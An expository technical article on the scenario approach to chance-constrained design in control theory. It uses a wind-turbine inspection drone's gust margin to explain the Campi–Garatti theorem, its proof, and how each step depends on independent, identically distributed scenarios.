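# The scenario approach to chance-constrained verification and its reliance on independent scenarios

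## Checking a design against sampled disturbances

The scenario approach is a method for designing or checking a system using a finite sample of the conditions it may meet. An engineer collects N examples of whatever is uncertain (gusts, loads, unknown parameters), finds the best design that meets the requirements for all N, and uses a theorem to bound the probability that the design will fail on a new example. The control theorists Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed the theory from the early 2000s onward. Its main advantage is that the bound requires no model of the uncertainty. The bound holds only if the examples are independent draws from one distribution and future conditions come from that same distribution.

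### Three requirements for one safety margin

Suppose a drone inspects wind turbines, and its controller keeps it at a minimum distance from the tower. Gusts push the drone about, so the engineer adds a safety margin of x centimetres. Let the disturbance, δ, be the number of centimetres that the strongest gust of a flight would push the drone towards the tower. The margin must satisfy δ ≤ x to prevent a collision, but the engineer wants the smallest x that does so because a large margin spoils the inspection. Nobody knows the distribution of gusts at the site, so the engineer must first decide what counts as satisfying this requirement.

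Robust design requires δ ≤ x to hold for every disturbance in some set. *Sensitivity-Based Robust NMPC for Close-Proximity Offshore Wind Turbine Inspection* (2026) gives such a margin for a real class of multirotor drones. Dividing an assumed maximum gust force by the drone's smallest possible mass gives the largest acceleration, a. If the controller makes no correction, a gust can displace the drone by at most ½aτ² in τ seconds. When a is 0.5 m/s², that is 25 cm after one second and 1 m after two. The guarantee holds for every gust up to the assumed maximum force, but not for stronger gusts.

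Robust design also has to handle events that almost never happen, however much that worsens the result. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, give an extreme example. A design value of zero is enough except for disturbances with total probability one in a million, which require a value of 1,000,000. The robust answer is therefore 1,000,000, but a design that allows a violation probability slightly above one in a million can use zero.

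A chance constraint makes that concession explicit. The requirement must hold with probability at least 1 − ε. If the engineer knows the distribution of δ, the best margin is the value that only a fraction ε of gusts exceed. But the engineer may not know the distribution, and a wrong assumption can make the margin too small. Suppose the engineer assumes a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 10 centimetres, and accepts ε = 0.01. The margin is then about 33 centimetres. If the gusts in fact follow an exponential distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, they exceed 33 centimetres on 3.6% of flights, and the margin should have been about 46 centimetres.

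The scenario program drops both the set and the model. The engineer takes N sampled gusts, δ₁ to δ_N, each of them a scenario, and solves

minimise x subject to δᵢ ≤ x for i = 1, …, N.

The solution, x\*, is simply the largest gust in the sample. With a single margin to choose, the robust and chance-constrained problems are just as easy once someone supplies the set or the distribution, but they become harder with many design variables. Calafiore and Campi point out that the robust version usually has infinitely many constraints, and that the designs satisfying a chance constraint may form a non-convex set even when each constraint is convex. In a convex set, any mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, and efficient solvers rely on this. The scenario program has N constraints and stays convex. But it enforces the requirement only for the N sampled gusts, so its value depends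 on how much we can infer from them about the next one.

### Two probabilities

Let P be the sampling distribution, the distribution from which the scenarios come. The violation probability V(x) of a margin x is the probability under P that a new gust exceeds it. For a general requirement, written f(x, δ) ≤ 0, it is

V(x) = P{δ : f(x, δ) > 0}.

The violation level ε is the largest V the engineer will accept, say 0.01, or one flight in a hundred.

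For a margin fixed in advance, V is just a number. The scenario solution x\* is different because it depends on which gusts turned up. A colleague who samples the same site on other days gets other gusts, another margin and another V. Some samples are so mild that they teach almost nothing; Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, mention the worst case, in which all N draws give the same scenario. No theorem can rule out such luck. It can only make it improbable, and so a scenario guarantee has the form

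Pᴺ{V(x\*) > ε} ≤ β,

where Pᴺ is the probability of drawing whole samples of N scenarios and β is the confidence parameter. So ε is about the next flight, and β is about the gusts already in the sample. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, likewise attributes the confidence parameter to the randomness of finite sampling.

The two probabilities can be merged into one overall probability. Among N + 1 independent gusts from one continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the next gust is larger than all the previous N with probability 1/(N + 1). With 99 sampled gusts, that is exactly 1%. But this 1% is an average over all the margins that different samples would have produced, and the engineer uses only one of them. With 99 gusts, 37% of samples give a margin whose violation probability is above 1%.

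β limits how often the procedure produces a bad margin. It is not the probability that this particular margin is bad given these particular gusts, because V(x\*) is fixed, though unknown, once the sample is drawn.

### The largest of N gusts

The 37% comes from a short calculation. Suppose P is continuous. Then there is a gust strength g that a new gust exceeds with probability exactly ε (if several values qualify, take the smallest). The margin x\* has a violation probability above ε precisely when x\* is less than g. Since x\* is the largest of the N gusts, that happens only when every one of them is less than g. Each gust falls below g with probability 1 − ε, and because the gusts are independent the probabilities multiply:

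Pᴺ{V(x\*) > ε} = (1 − ε)ᴺ.

To push this below β the engineer needs

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, the right-hand side is 11.513/0.01005, or about 1,145.5, so 1,146 gusts are enough. Reducing β by a factor of 100,000, to 10⁻¹⁰, only doubles the sample to 2,292, whereas reducing ε by a factor of ten, to 0.001, multiplies it by about ten, to 11,508.

If the distribution is not continuous, (1 − ε)ᴺ is still an upper bound on the probability that the margin is wrong, but it may not be the exact value. Suppose every gust pushes the drone either 0 or 50 centimetres, with a 5% chance of 50. The margin is then wrong only if all N sampled gusts were zeros, which has probability 0.95ᴺ, less than the bound of 0.99ᴺ for ε = 0.01. Chen and Zhou (2008) proved in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* that the bound holds for every distribution and is exact for continuous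 ones.

The engineer could instead have fixed the margin at 60 centimetres before looking at any data, then checked whether 1,146 sampled gusts all stayed below it. A margin with V above 0.01 would pass this test with probability less than 0.99¹¹⁴⁶, again about 10⁻⁵. So in this problem, fitting the margin to the data requires no more scenarios than testing one chosen beforehand.

That holds only when there is one number to choose. In the gust problem, ties aside, removing the largest gust shrinks the margin and removing any other leaves it unchanged. Calafiore and Campi call a scenario whose removal changes the solution a support constraint. If the engineer chooses a lower limit as well as an upper one, so that the design is the narrowest interval containing all N values, there are two support constraints and more samples are needed. With ε and β both at 0.005, Chen and Zhou find that the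 interval needs 1,483 samples; the one-sided margin needs 1,058.

### What the calculation assumes

Multiplying the N probabilities together assumed that the scenarios are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they all come from one distribution and none carries information about another. Gusts from flights on widely separated days might meet this assumption. If a record repeats one gust N times, its scenarios are not independent, and the chance of a bad margin is 1 − ε, or 99%, however long the record is.

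The designer chooses what counts as one scenario, and a sensible choice can remove some dependence. In one of their control examples, Campi and colleagues draw 1,042 disturbances, each a sequence of 300 time steps. Values within a sequence may depend on one another to any degree, as long as the sequences are independent. The drone example similarly treats the strongest gust of each flight as one scenario, rather than every reading of the wind sensor.

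The other assumption is about the future, and the calculation does not use it. V is a probability under P. Interpreting it as the fraction of future flights on which a gust will exceed the margin requires assuming that the future distribution, Q, equals P regardless of which sample was drawn. Calafiore and Campi remark on the "double role" of P, which both generates the scenarios and measures the quality of the result. If the drone moves to a windier site, the theorem remains true, but it still applies to the old site.

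This assumption is easy to overlook because it is often part of a definition instead of a listed hypothesis. In *Scen-Opt*, a software toolbox for scenario programs, Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026) define risk as the probability that a "newly drawn scenario" makes the decision inappropriate, and a newly drawn scenario comes from P by construction. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) states the assumption more openly. Its method generates artificial noise values to bound the real noise in an experiment, on the condition that the real noise "lives on the same probability space".

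The literature often describes such bounds as "distribution-free", meaning that they hold for any P. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) states that the uncertainty need not be Gaussian, or even bounded. In the gust calculation, the bound holds for any P because the strength g depends on P but drops out of the answer. But P describes only a single gust. The bound also assumes that the sampled gusts and the next one are independent and all follow the same P. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (2025), on prediction sets for regression and classification, makes similar assumptions. Its guarantees hold "without any assumptions on the underlying data distribution", but only for independent samples from an "unknown, time-invariant distribution". Independence and time-invariance are strong assumptions for wind.

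### Simulators and records

Scenarios can come from a simulator or from records, and the source determines which assumption most needs checking. With a simulator, the engineer chooses P and a random number generator draws the scenarios, so they are independent if the program is correct. Q equals P only if the simulated gusts have the same distribution as those at the site, and more simulator runs cannot show whether they do.

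Calafiore and Campi allow the P in a simulation to express how much importance the designer attaches to different cases, rather than how often they occur. Campi and colleagues vary two unknown plant parameters uniformly over a square, draw 5,206 pairs, and obtain a controller that works for all but at most 1% of the square's area, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. This 1% applies to the plants met in practice only if they are spread evenly over the square.

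With recorded gusts, by contrast, the disturbances are real and the engineer need not be able to write down P. Calafiore and Campi noted in 2005 that their bound also applies when P is unknown and the samples are observations. Later work made this use central. *The scenario approach* (Garatti, 2021) says that many control scientists still see the theory as a way to choose sample sizes for randomised design, but presents it as a general basis for making decisions from data. *The risk of making decisions from data* (Garatti and Campi, 2021) describes scenarios as past experience and assumes no knowledge of P. It does assume i.i.d. draws, but weather-station records don't come from a random number generator that would enforce this.

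### From heating oil to scenario programs

Chance constraints began in the 1950s, when Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds were helping Standard Oil of New Jersey schedule the production, storage and distribution of heating oil (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958, *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*). They first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game, which is essentially robust design, as Charnes, Cooper and colleagues later recalled (1972, *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*). The solution implied that nature had a "clairvoyant malevolence", which did not seem right for weather. The company's policy was also to meet all demand, and it had failed to do so on several occasions. They wanted a rule that would almost always hold, so they required it to hold with a set probability under a joint distribution they took as known. *Chance-Constrained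 Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) gave the idea its name.

Control theorists began using sampling in the 1990s for robustness problems that were too hard to compute exactly. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, and Khargonekar and Tikku independently derived the sample size needed to estimate the worst value of a single quantity. Their formula gives 1,146 samples for the gust margin.

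Calafiore and Campi extended the approach to designs with many variables in 2005. They proved that in a convex scenario program with n design variables the violation probability averages at most n/(N + 1), and from this they derived a sufficient sample size, N ≥ n/(εβ) − 1. This result is general, but for the gust margin it requires 9,999,999 gusts, far more than necessary. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) brought the method to a wide family of control problems with a much better bound, which would require 1,898. *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (Campi and Garatti, 2008) gave a bound that is exact for a class of convex problems. For a single variable it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, which brings the number back to 1,146.

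## The Campi–Garatti theorem and where its proof uses independence

In the gust problem, one scenario determines the whole design. When a controller has ten gains, the optimiser fits ten numbers to the sample, and up to ten scenarios may jointly determine them. Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 how many more scenarios the extra gains require. Some steps of their proof need independent scenarios, some need scenarios from a single distribution, and others work for any scenarios.

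### The theorem and a worked example

Let the design x consist of d numbers. The scenario program minimises a linear cost over x, subject to f(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for N i.i.d. scenarios. For every disturbance, the designs that meet the requirement must form a closed convex set. Every sample, whatever its size, must leave a region of acceptable designs with some room inside it, and exactly one of them must be the cheapest. If several tie, a fixed rule for choosing between them is enough, such as taking the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Under these conditions

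Pᴺ{V(x\*) > ε} ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, where i runs from 0 to d − 1

and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The two sides are equal when the problem is fully supported, which means that exactly d scenarios are support constraints, with probability one, for every sample size from d upward. To plan a study, the engineer picks ε and β and looks for the smallest N that brings the sum down to β.

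For d = 1 the sum reduces to the gust result, and for d = 2 it reproduces the sample size that Chen and Zhou found for the narrowest interval.

The sum is also the probability of fewer than d failures in N independent trials that each fail with probability ε. The scenario solution satisfies all N of its scenarios by construction, but because it was fitted to them, the theorem gives it only as much confidence as a design fixed in advance would have after failing d − 1 of N tests.

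Campi and Garatti illustrate the theorem by finding the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 points (u, y) drawn independently from an unknown density in the plane. In the drone's case, u could be the forecast wind speed and y the drift, so that the strip predicts drift from the forecast. The strip has three design variables (its half-width, and the slope and height of its centre line), so d = 3. V is the probability that a new point falls outside the strip. For ε = 0.01, the three terms of the sum are 6.3 × 10⁻⁸, 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ and 8.72 × 10⁻⁶, which add up to 9.8 × 10⁻⁶. The strip therefore contains at least 99% of the probability, except in about one sample in 100,000. The sum is exact rather than an upper bound because the problem is fully supported.

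Suppose the task were instead to find the smallest disk that contains all the points. The disk also has three variables, two for its centre and one for its radius, so the same bound holds, but it is no longer exact. If two points are far apart and all the others lie near the middle of the segment between them, those two points alone determine the disk, so there are only two support constraints.

### Why at most d scenarios can be support constraints

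The number d appears in the theorem because a feasible convex program with d variables has at most d support constraints, as Calafiore and Campi proved in 2005.

The case d = 2 illustrates the idea. Suppose that three scenarios A, B and C were all support constraints. Removing A would then allow a design x_A with a lower objective value than x\*. This design meets every requirement except A's, because if it met A's too, x\* would not be optimal. Removing B or C gives x_B and x_C in the same way. Draw a line segment from x\* to each of these three designs. Every point on the segment to x_A satisfies all the requirements other than A's, since both ends do and the sets are convex.

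A line of constant objective value, slightly lower than the value at x\*, crosses all three segments. One of the three crossing points lies between the other two or coincides with one of them. If this middle point is on the segment to x_B, for example, the outer two both satisfy B, so by convexity the middle one does too. It already satisfied every other constraint, so it is an acceptable design with a lower objective value than x\*, which is impossible.

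With d variables, there are d + 1 crossing points in a flat surface of d − 1 dimensions. By Radon's theorem, these points can be split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap, and any point in the overlap satisfies every requirement for the same reason as before. Calafiore and Campi reach the same conclusion through a longer chain of intersections.

This argument does not use probability, so it holds even when scenarios depend on one another, come from a changing distribution or are copies of each other. Dependence may affect the guarantee, but not by raising the number of support constraints.

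Feasibility matters here because an infeasible program can have d + 1 support constraints. *Random Convex Programs* (Calafiore, 2010) showed that the bound can fail when a solution sometimes doesn't exist, although Campi and Garatti had remarked, without proof, that it still holds. In Calafiore's counterexample, the disturbance is a coin toss and the design is one number x. Heads requires x to be at least 1, and tails requires it to lie between −2 and −1. Two tosses give both results with probability 0.5, and then no design exists. Otherwise, the design fails on the next toss with probability 0.5. So the probability of obtaining a design with V above 0.4 is 0.5, while the formula for d = 1 bounds it by 0.6² = 0.36.

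Calafiore proved that, under some regularity conditions, the bound is valid again with d + 1 in place of d. Gaussian disturbances are unbounded, so a linear program with Gaussian coefficients will usually be infeasible for some samples, and its user should count one extra variable.

### The proof for fully supported problems

For a fully supported problem with a sample of m scenarios, the proof derives an identity that holds for every m ≥ d, and only then sets m = N.

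The proof begins by sorting the possible samples according to which d positions the support constraints occupy. With one design variable and three gusts, there are three groups, depending on whether the largest gust comes first, second or third. In general there are C(m, d) groups. They do not overlap, and together they cover every sample apart from a set of probability zero. The sorting relies on full support, not directly on independence or identical distribution. But duplicate scenarios can destroy full support. If a record contains every gust twice, removing one copy of the largest leaves the other in place, so no scenario is a support constraint. In the gust problem, duplicates have probability zero because the gusts are drawn independently from a continuous distribution.

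Now consider the group of samples in which the first d scenarios are the support constraints, and let x_d be the design computed from those d alone. Apart from events of probability zero, a sample belongs to this group exactly when x_d satisfies the other m − d scenarios. If a sample is in the group, none of the other scenarios is a support constraint, so removing them one at a time never changes the solution, and the solution to the full program must be x_d. Conversely, if x_d satisfies the other scenarios, adding them does not change the solution, so none of them is a support constraint and the support constraints must be the first d. This argument is again geometric and would hold for any scenarios in a fully supported problem.

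The i.i.d. assumption enters with the next line of the proof. Fix the first d scenarios and let α be the violation probability of x_d. Each remaining scenario satisfies x_d with probability 1 − α, so all of them do with probability

(1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ.

Each remaining scenario has to come from P, because α is a probability under P. If the later flights took place in a calmer season, x_d would satisfy their constraints with probability greater than 1 − α. The remaining scenarios must also be independent of the first d, because otherwise fixing the first d would change the probabilities for the rest. And they must be independent of one another, because otherwise their probabilities can't simply be multiplied, as in the record that repeats one gust.

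Careless data processing can break this step even when the flights are independent. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) applies the scenario bounds to i.i.d. test cases. In its proof, each test case gives a constraint set that depends only on that case's data. An engineer who rescaled every gust by the largest one in the record would lose that property, because each constraint would then depend on the whole record.

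The value of α depends on the first d scenarios, so it is random too. Let F(α) be the probability that the violation probability of x_d is at most α. Averaging over F gives the probability of the group:

∫₀¹ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ dF(α).

By symmetry, every other group has the same probability. The solution does not depend on the order of the scenarios, so no set of d positions is likelier than another to hold the support constraints. There are C(m, d) groups and their probabilities add up to one, hence

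C(m, d) ∫₀¹ (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ᵈ dF(α) = 1 for every m ≥ d.

Symmetry alone does not require independence, only that the scenarios are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent scenarios from a changing distribution are not exchangeable. Suppose the site grows windier over the season, so that gust i has the distribution of the strongest of i ordinary gusts. Among 99 such gusts, the last is the largest with probability 2% and the first with probability 0.02%, whereas under symmetry each would have a probability of about 1%. There would also be no single P for α to refer to.

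The identity determines F completely. Write k for m − d. The identity then gives the average of (1 − α)ᵏ for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and these averages are the moments of 1 − α. Only one distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 can have a given list of moments, a result known as the Hausdorff moment theorem. The function

F(α) = αᵈ

has the right ones, so it is the answer. This step is pure analysis, but it needs the identity for every m, with the same F each time. The i.i.d. assumption must therefore cover hypothetical samples of every length, although the engineer collects only N scenarios.

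This step also shows that the distribution of x_d's violation probability does not depend on the unknown distribution P, the cost or the shape of the constraints, although all three affect x_d itself. For a margin equal to a single gust, F(α) = α, so its violation probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the wind is like.

The rest is integration. Set m = N. Within each group, the solution of the whole program is the design computed from the d support constraints, so V(x\*) equals α. Keeping only the values of α above ε gives

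Pᴺ{V(x\*) > ε} = C(N, d) ∫ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ · d · αᵈ⁻¹ dα, with α running from ε to 1.

Repeated integration by parts turns this into the sum in the theorem. This calculation requires no assumptions about the data, but the factor (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ in the integrand comes from the i.i.d. step and is no longer justified if that step fails.

The same integral shows why the 2006 bound was weaker. Without knowing F, one can only bound (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ above by (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ over this range, which gives the 2006 bound, C(N, d)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. In the strip example this bound is 48.4, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

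### The distribution of V and its mean

The expression under the integral is the probability density of V(x\*). It is the Beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1. Its mean follows directly:

E[V(x\*)] = C(N, d) · d · ∫₀¹ αᵈ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵈ dα = C(N, d) · d · d!(N − d)!/(N + 1)! = d/(N + 1).

For the strip, the violation probability has a mean of 3/1,651, or 0.18%, and a standard deviation of 0.10%. It is therefore typically well below the guaranteed 1%. The guarantee is loose because it has to hold for all but one sample in 100,000.

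Fully supported problems therefore attain the upper bound on the mean of V that Calafiore and Campi proved in 2005. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) notes that the bounds on the distribution of V are also tight for these problems.

A newer proof separates the two assumptions more clearly. In *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, Calafiore (2026) computes a design from N scenarios and then draws M fresh ones. Once the design is fixed, it satisfies all M with probability (1 − V)ᴹ. This requires the fresh scenarios to follow P and to be independent of one another and of the original sample.

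Because the N + M scenarios are exchangeable, choosing N of them at random as the design sample doesn't change the probability that the design satisfies the other M. In a fully supported problem, the design satisfies those M exactly when the chosen N include all d support constraints of the combined sample, which happens with probability C(N, d)/C(N + M, d). The average of (1 − V)ᴹ therefore equals this ratio for every M, and only the Beta distribution has those moments.

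When M = 1, there are no probabilities to multiply, so a bound on the average needs only exchangeable scenarios. The average of 1 − V is (N + 1 − d)/(N + 1), which again gives a mean of d/(N + 1) for V. The proof needs independence for the powers with M above 1, which determine the rest of the distribution, including the far tail that β measures.

### How many scenarios the theorem requires

Campi and Garatti tabulate N for a design with ten variables and β = 10⁻⁵. Recomputing the smallest N for three violation levels gives the same values as theirs:

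| Violation level ε | N from the 2008 theorem | N from the 2006 bound | Mean V at the 2008 value of N, if fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 581 | 1,344 | 1.7% |
| 0.01 | 2,942 | 8,675 | 0.34% |
| 0.001 | 29,513 | 112,686 | 0.034% |

The older bound requires 2.3 times as many scenarios at ε = 0.05 and 3.8 times as many at 0.001.

The product Nε hardly changes down the table, at 29.1, 29.4 and 29.5. It is the average number of failures that a design with V = ε would have in N fresh trials. The theorem requires this average to be large enough that the probability of fewer than ten failures is at most one in 100,000. The required value depends mostly on d and β, so when those are fixed, N is nearly proportional to 1/ε.

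Calafiore's 2010 paper contains a formula that shows all three influences at once. A standard inequality for binomial tails, due to Chernoff, bounds the theorem's sum by exp(−(Nε − d + 1)²/(2Nε)). Requiring this to be at most β and dropping a term that only helps gives

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d − 1)

for problems that are always feasible. *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization* (2026) likewise restates the theorem for samples that grow in proportion to d + log(1/β).

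The formula is convenient but overestimates the number of scenarios needed, giving 4,103 where the exact sum gives 2,942. Campi and colleagues used a slightly looser version, with d in place of d − 1, in the control example with 5,206 sampled plants. That controller has two gains, but d is 3 because the worst-case cost is also a variable in the program. Solving the exact sum for the same ε and β gives 2,901 plants.

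The required number of scenarios N grows moderately with the number of design variables d. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, going from one variable to ten raises N from 1,146 to 2,942, or about 200 scenarios per added variable. In any fully supported problem with a small β, N cannot fall much below d/ε, because the mean violation probability is already about ε when N = d/ε.

As with the gust margin, N grows slowly as β shrinks because β enters through its logarithm. For ten variables and ε = 0.01, cutting β from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises N from 2,942 to 4,445, an increase of about 50%. Near N = 2,942, each further scenario lowers β by about 0.7%, and these reductions compound. Campi and colleagues conclude that β can be 10⁻¹⁰ or even 10⁻²⁰, "in practice zero". Reducing ε raises N much faster. A failure with a probability of one in a thousand occurs about once in a thousand scenarios, so a sample must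 contain thousands of scenarios to reveal such failures.

A tiny β depends on independence more than any other number in the guarantee does, because the compounding that makes it tiny comes from multiplying probabilities. Suppose the 1,650 points in the strip example were 165 independent points, each recorded ten times. The program would return the same strip as it would for the 165 points, and the probability that V exceeds 1% would be 77%, not one in 100,000. An engineer who reports β = 10⁻¹⁰ for recorded data is implicitly claiming that the probability of such a defect in the record is at most 10⁻¹⁰, which hardly anyone could justify for wind data.

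### Problems with fewer support constraints

The equality holds only for fully supported problems. To prove the inequality for other convex programs, Campi and Garatti replace the solution x\* with a ball centred at x\* and enlarge the ball until it reaches the boundaries of d constraints. A disturbance violates the ball if it rules out any point in it, so the ball's violation probability is at least as large as that of x\*. In ordinary cases the ball has exactly d support constraints. The proof above then applies to it with almost no changes, and the exact result for the ball is an upper bound for x\*.

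The proof must still handle cases in which several constraints touch the ball at once. Campi and Garatti shift every constraint by a small random amount, which they call "heating", prove the bound for the shifted problem, and then let the shifts shrink to zero. They draw the shifts independently, so the pairs of scenario and shift are still i.i.d. Calafiore's 2010 proof instead attaches a random label to each scenario and, where there are too few support constraints, adds the scenarios with the highest labels until the set is full. Neither device requires any further assumption about the data, so the inequality rests on the same sampling assumptions as the equality.

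The gap between the theorem's bound and the exact probability varies a great deal. Calafiore's 2026 paper analyzes a case with two margins, which for the drone could be its margins towards the tower and towards the ground. If the two components of a gust are independent and continuous, the same gust sets both margins with probability 1/N, and otherwise two different gusts do. With N = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the exact probability that V exceeds ε is 4.77 × 10⁻⁴, only slightly below the theorem's bound of 4.79 × 10⁻⁴ for d = 2.

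Suppose a drone has ten margins for ten directions, and every gust pushes equally hard in all of them. The largest gust then sets all ten margins and is the only support constraint. With ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, 1,146 gusts are enough, but an engineer who bases the sample size on the ten variables will collect 2,942.

The theorem's d can be replaced by the largest number of support constraints that can occur with positive probability, which Calafiore calls Helly's dimension. Zhang et al. (2015) point out that it never exceeds the number of variables, and derive smaller values for problems with particular kinds of structure. In the example with ten margins it is 1, so the engineer can use the theorem with d = 1. Justifying a smaller d requires an argument about the problem made before the data arrive. If no such argument is available, the engineer can instead use a bound based on the complexity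 observed once the design is known.

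## Bounds computed after the design is known

Under the 2008 theorem, the engineer with ten margins has to plan for 2,942 gusts, even if a single gust later turns out to set all ten. The theorem can't account for this because the engineer fixes the violation level before the data arrive. Later theorems let the violation level depend on the solution, but they still assume i.i.d. scenarios, and V is still a probability under P.

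### Counting the support constraints

Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, proposed solving the scenario program first, counting its support constraints, and only then computing a violation level ε(k) from the count k. Counting takes little work. The engineer removes, one at a time, the scenarios whose constraints hold with equality and checks whether the solution changes. To compute ε(k), the engineer finds the one value of t between 0 and 1 that satisfies

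(β/(N + 1)) Σ C(m, k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ, where m runs from k to N,

and takes ε(k) = 1 − t. The probability of drawing a sample for which V(x\*) exceeds ε(k) is then at most β.

The theorem has two conditions besides convexity and i.i.d. sampling. First, a solution must exist for every sample, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Second, the support constraints alone must reproduce the solution with probability one, a condition Campi and Garatti call non-degeneracy. A record that contains every gust twice violates non-degeneracy.

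The equation is easier to understand in terms of N + 1 independent trials that each fail with probability ε. Multiplying both sides by (N + 1)εᵏ⁺¹ turns it into

(k + 1) · Pr(exactly k + 1 failures) = β · Pr(at least k + 1 failures).

For a small β, at least k + 1 failures are almost certain at the solution, so ε(k) is roughly the failure rate at which exactly k + 1 failures would have probability β/(k + 1).

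Campi and Garatti illustrate the method by drawing 1,000 points in a space of 100 dimensions and finding the smallest sphere that contains them. The sphere has 101 variables, and they set β = 10⁻⁶. The 2008 theorem then bounds the probability that a new point falls outside the sphere by 15.17%. But only 28 points lay on the sphere's surface, and ε(28) is 6.71%. Since they had generated the points, they could compute the true probability, which was 3.67%. In 500 repetitions, the number of points on the surface ranged from 20 to 43, and the true probability never exceeded the bound.

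Suppose the engineer has 1,146 gusts for the ten margins and β = 10⁻⁵. The 2008 theorem gives a bound of 2.6%. If one gust sets all ten margins, the equation gives ε(1) = 1.49%. If the engineer could prove beforehand that one gust always sets them, the bound would be 1%. Lowering ε(1) to 1% takes 1,712 gusts, so observing the count saves about two thirds as many gusts as proving it would.

Campi and Garatti show that replacing d with k in the 2008 formula gives a bound that is false in general. For the sphere, this substitution would give 5.97%. A problem that happened to have few support constraints but could have had many has a slightly weaker guarantee than one that can never have many. No valid rule can improve on the 2008 bound for every k, because that bound is exact for fully supported problems. The new ε(k) is slightly worse than the 2008 bound when k is close to d.

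### Where the proof uses independence

The proof starts with the same i.i.d. step as in 2008. For a sample of exactly k scenarios, let F_k(v) be the probability that all k are support constraints and that the solution's violation probability is at most v. In a sample of m scenarios, the probability of having exactly k support constraints is then

C(m, k) ∫ (1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵏ dF_k(v).

The factor (1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵏ again requires the remaining scenarios to be independent draws from P. For every m, these probabilities sum to 1 over all k. In a fully supported problem only one k contributes, so this identity determines its distribution. Here the identity involves several unknown distributions, so many combinations of them satisfy it, and the bound must hold for the worst one.

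We multiply the identity for each m from 0 to N by β/(N + 1) and add the results. The right-hand sides sum to β. On the left, the factor multiplying dF_k(v) is the left-hand side of the equation for ε(k), with t = 1 − v. Whenever v is above ε(k), this factor exceeds C(N, k)(1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. Integrating C(N, k)(1 − v)ᴺ⁻ᵏ against dF_k(v) over those values of v, then summing over k, equals the probability that V exceeds the reported level, so that probability is at most β.

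### Lower bounds on the violation probability

A design with a very small V may be needlessly cautious, so an engineer may also want to know how small V could be. Garatti and Campi (2019), in *Risk and complexity in scenario optimization*, extended the method to give both limits, under the same conditions. Their equation is

C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ = (β/2N) Σ C(i, k) tⁱ⁻ᵏ + (β/6N) Σ C(j, k) tʲ⁻ᵏ,

where i runs from k to N − 1 and j from N + 1 to 4N. It has two solutions. The smaller t gives the upper limit, 1 − t, and the larger gives the lower limit, or zero if 1 − t is negative. With confidence 1 − β, V lies between the two. For the sphere with 28 support constraints, the interval runs from about 0.8% to 6.8%, and the true 3.67% is near its middle.

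As N grows, the interval narrows around k/N, so in a large sample the count alone nearly determines V. Garatti and Campi checked this on a problem much like the drone's, with 400 margins and 1,000 sampled points. They used two distributions that differed in how often a shock moved all 400 coordinates together, and solved the problem 100,000 times for each. The two distributions gave very different spreads of V, but in both cases V followed the count as predicted by the theorem, which uses no information about either distribution.

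### Non-convex problems

Convexity is what limits the number of support constraints to d. Without it, every scenario in the sample can be one. Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, in *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making*, dispense with any such limit. Their theorem covers every procedure that turns a sample into one definite decision, as long as the decision satisfies all the scenarios in the sample. The procedure may be an algorithm that stops short of the optimum. The engineer looks for a small group of scenarios from which the same procedure returns the same decision. If the group has k members, the violation level for k < N is

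ε(k) = 1 − (β / (N · C(N, k)))^(1/(N − k)).

The proof uses the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. For any k positions in the sample, if the decision computed from those k scenarios has a violation probability above ε(k), the other N − k scenarios all satisfy it with probability at most (1 − ε(k))ᴺ⁻ᵏ, because the scenarios are independent. There are C(N, k) choices of positions, and the formula for ε(k) makes the sum of these bounds over all choices equal to β/N for each k. The proof does not require non-degeneracy or the smallest possible group, though a larger group gives a weaker bound.

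Their control example has a system with two state variables and uncertain dynamics. The controller must bring the state close to zero in eight steps, using only whole-number inputs from −5 to 5. For this kind of problem, earlier theory guarantees only that at most 511 scenarios matter, which is useless when N is 1,000. Removing scenarios one at a time left three that gave the same inputs as the full set. With β = 10⁻⁶, the bound on the probability of violation is 3.9%, so the final state lands within 0.0257 of zero in each coordinate with probability at least 96.1%. In 100 repetitions with new samples, between three and seven scenarios remained, and the bound held every time.

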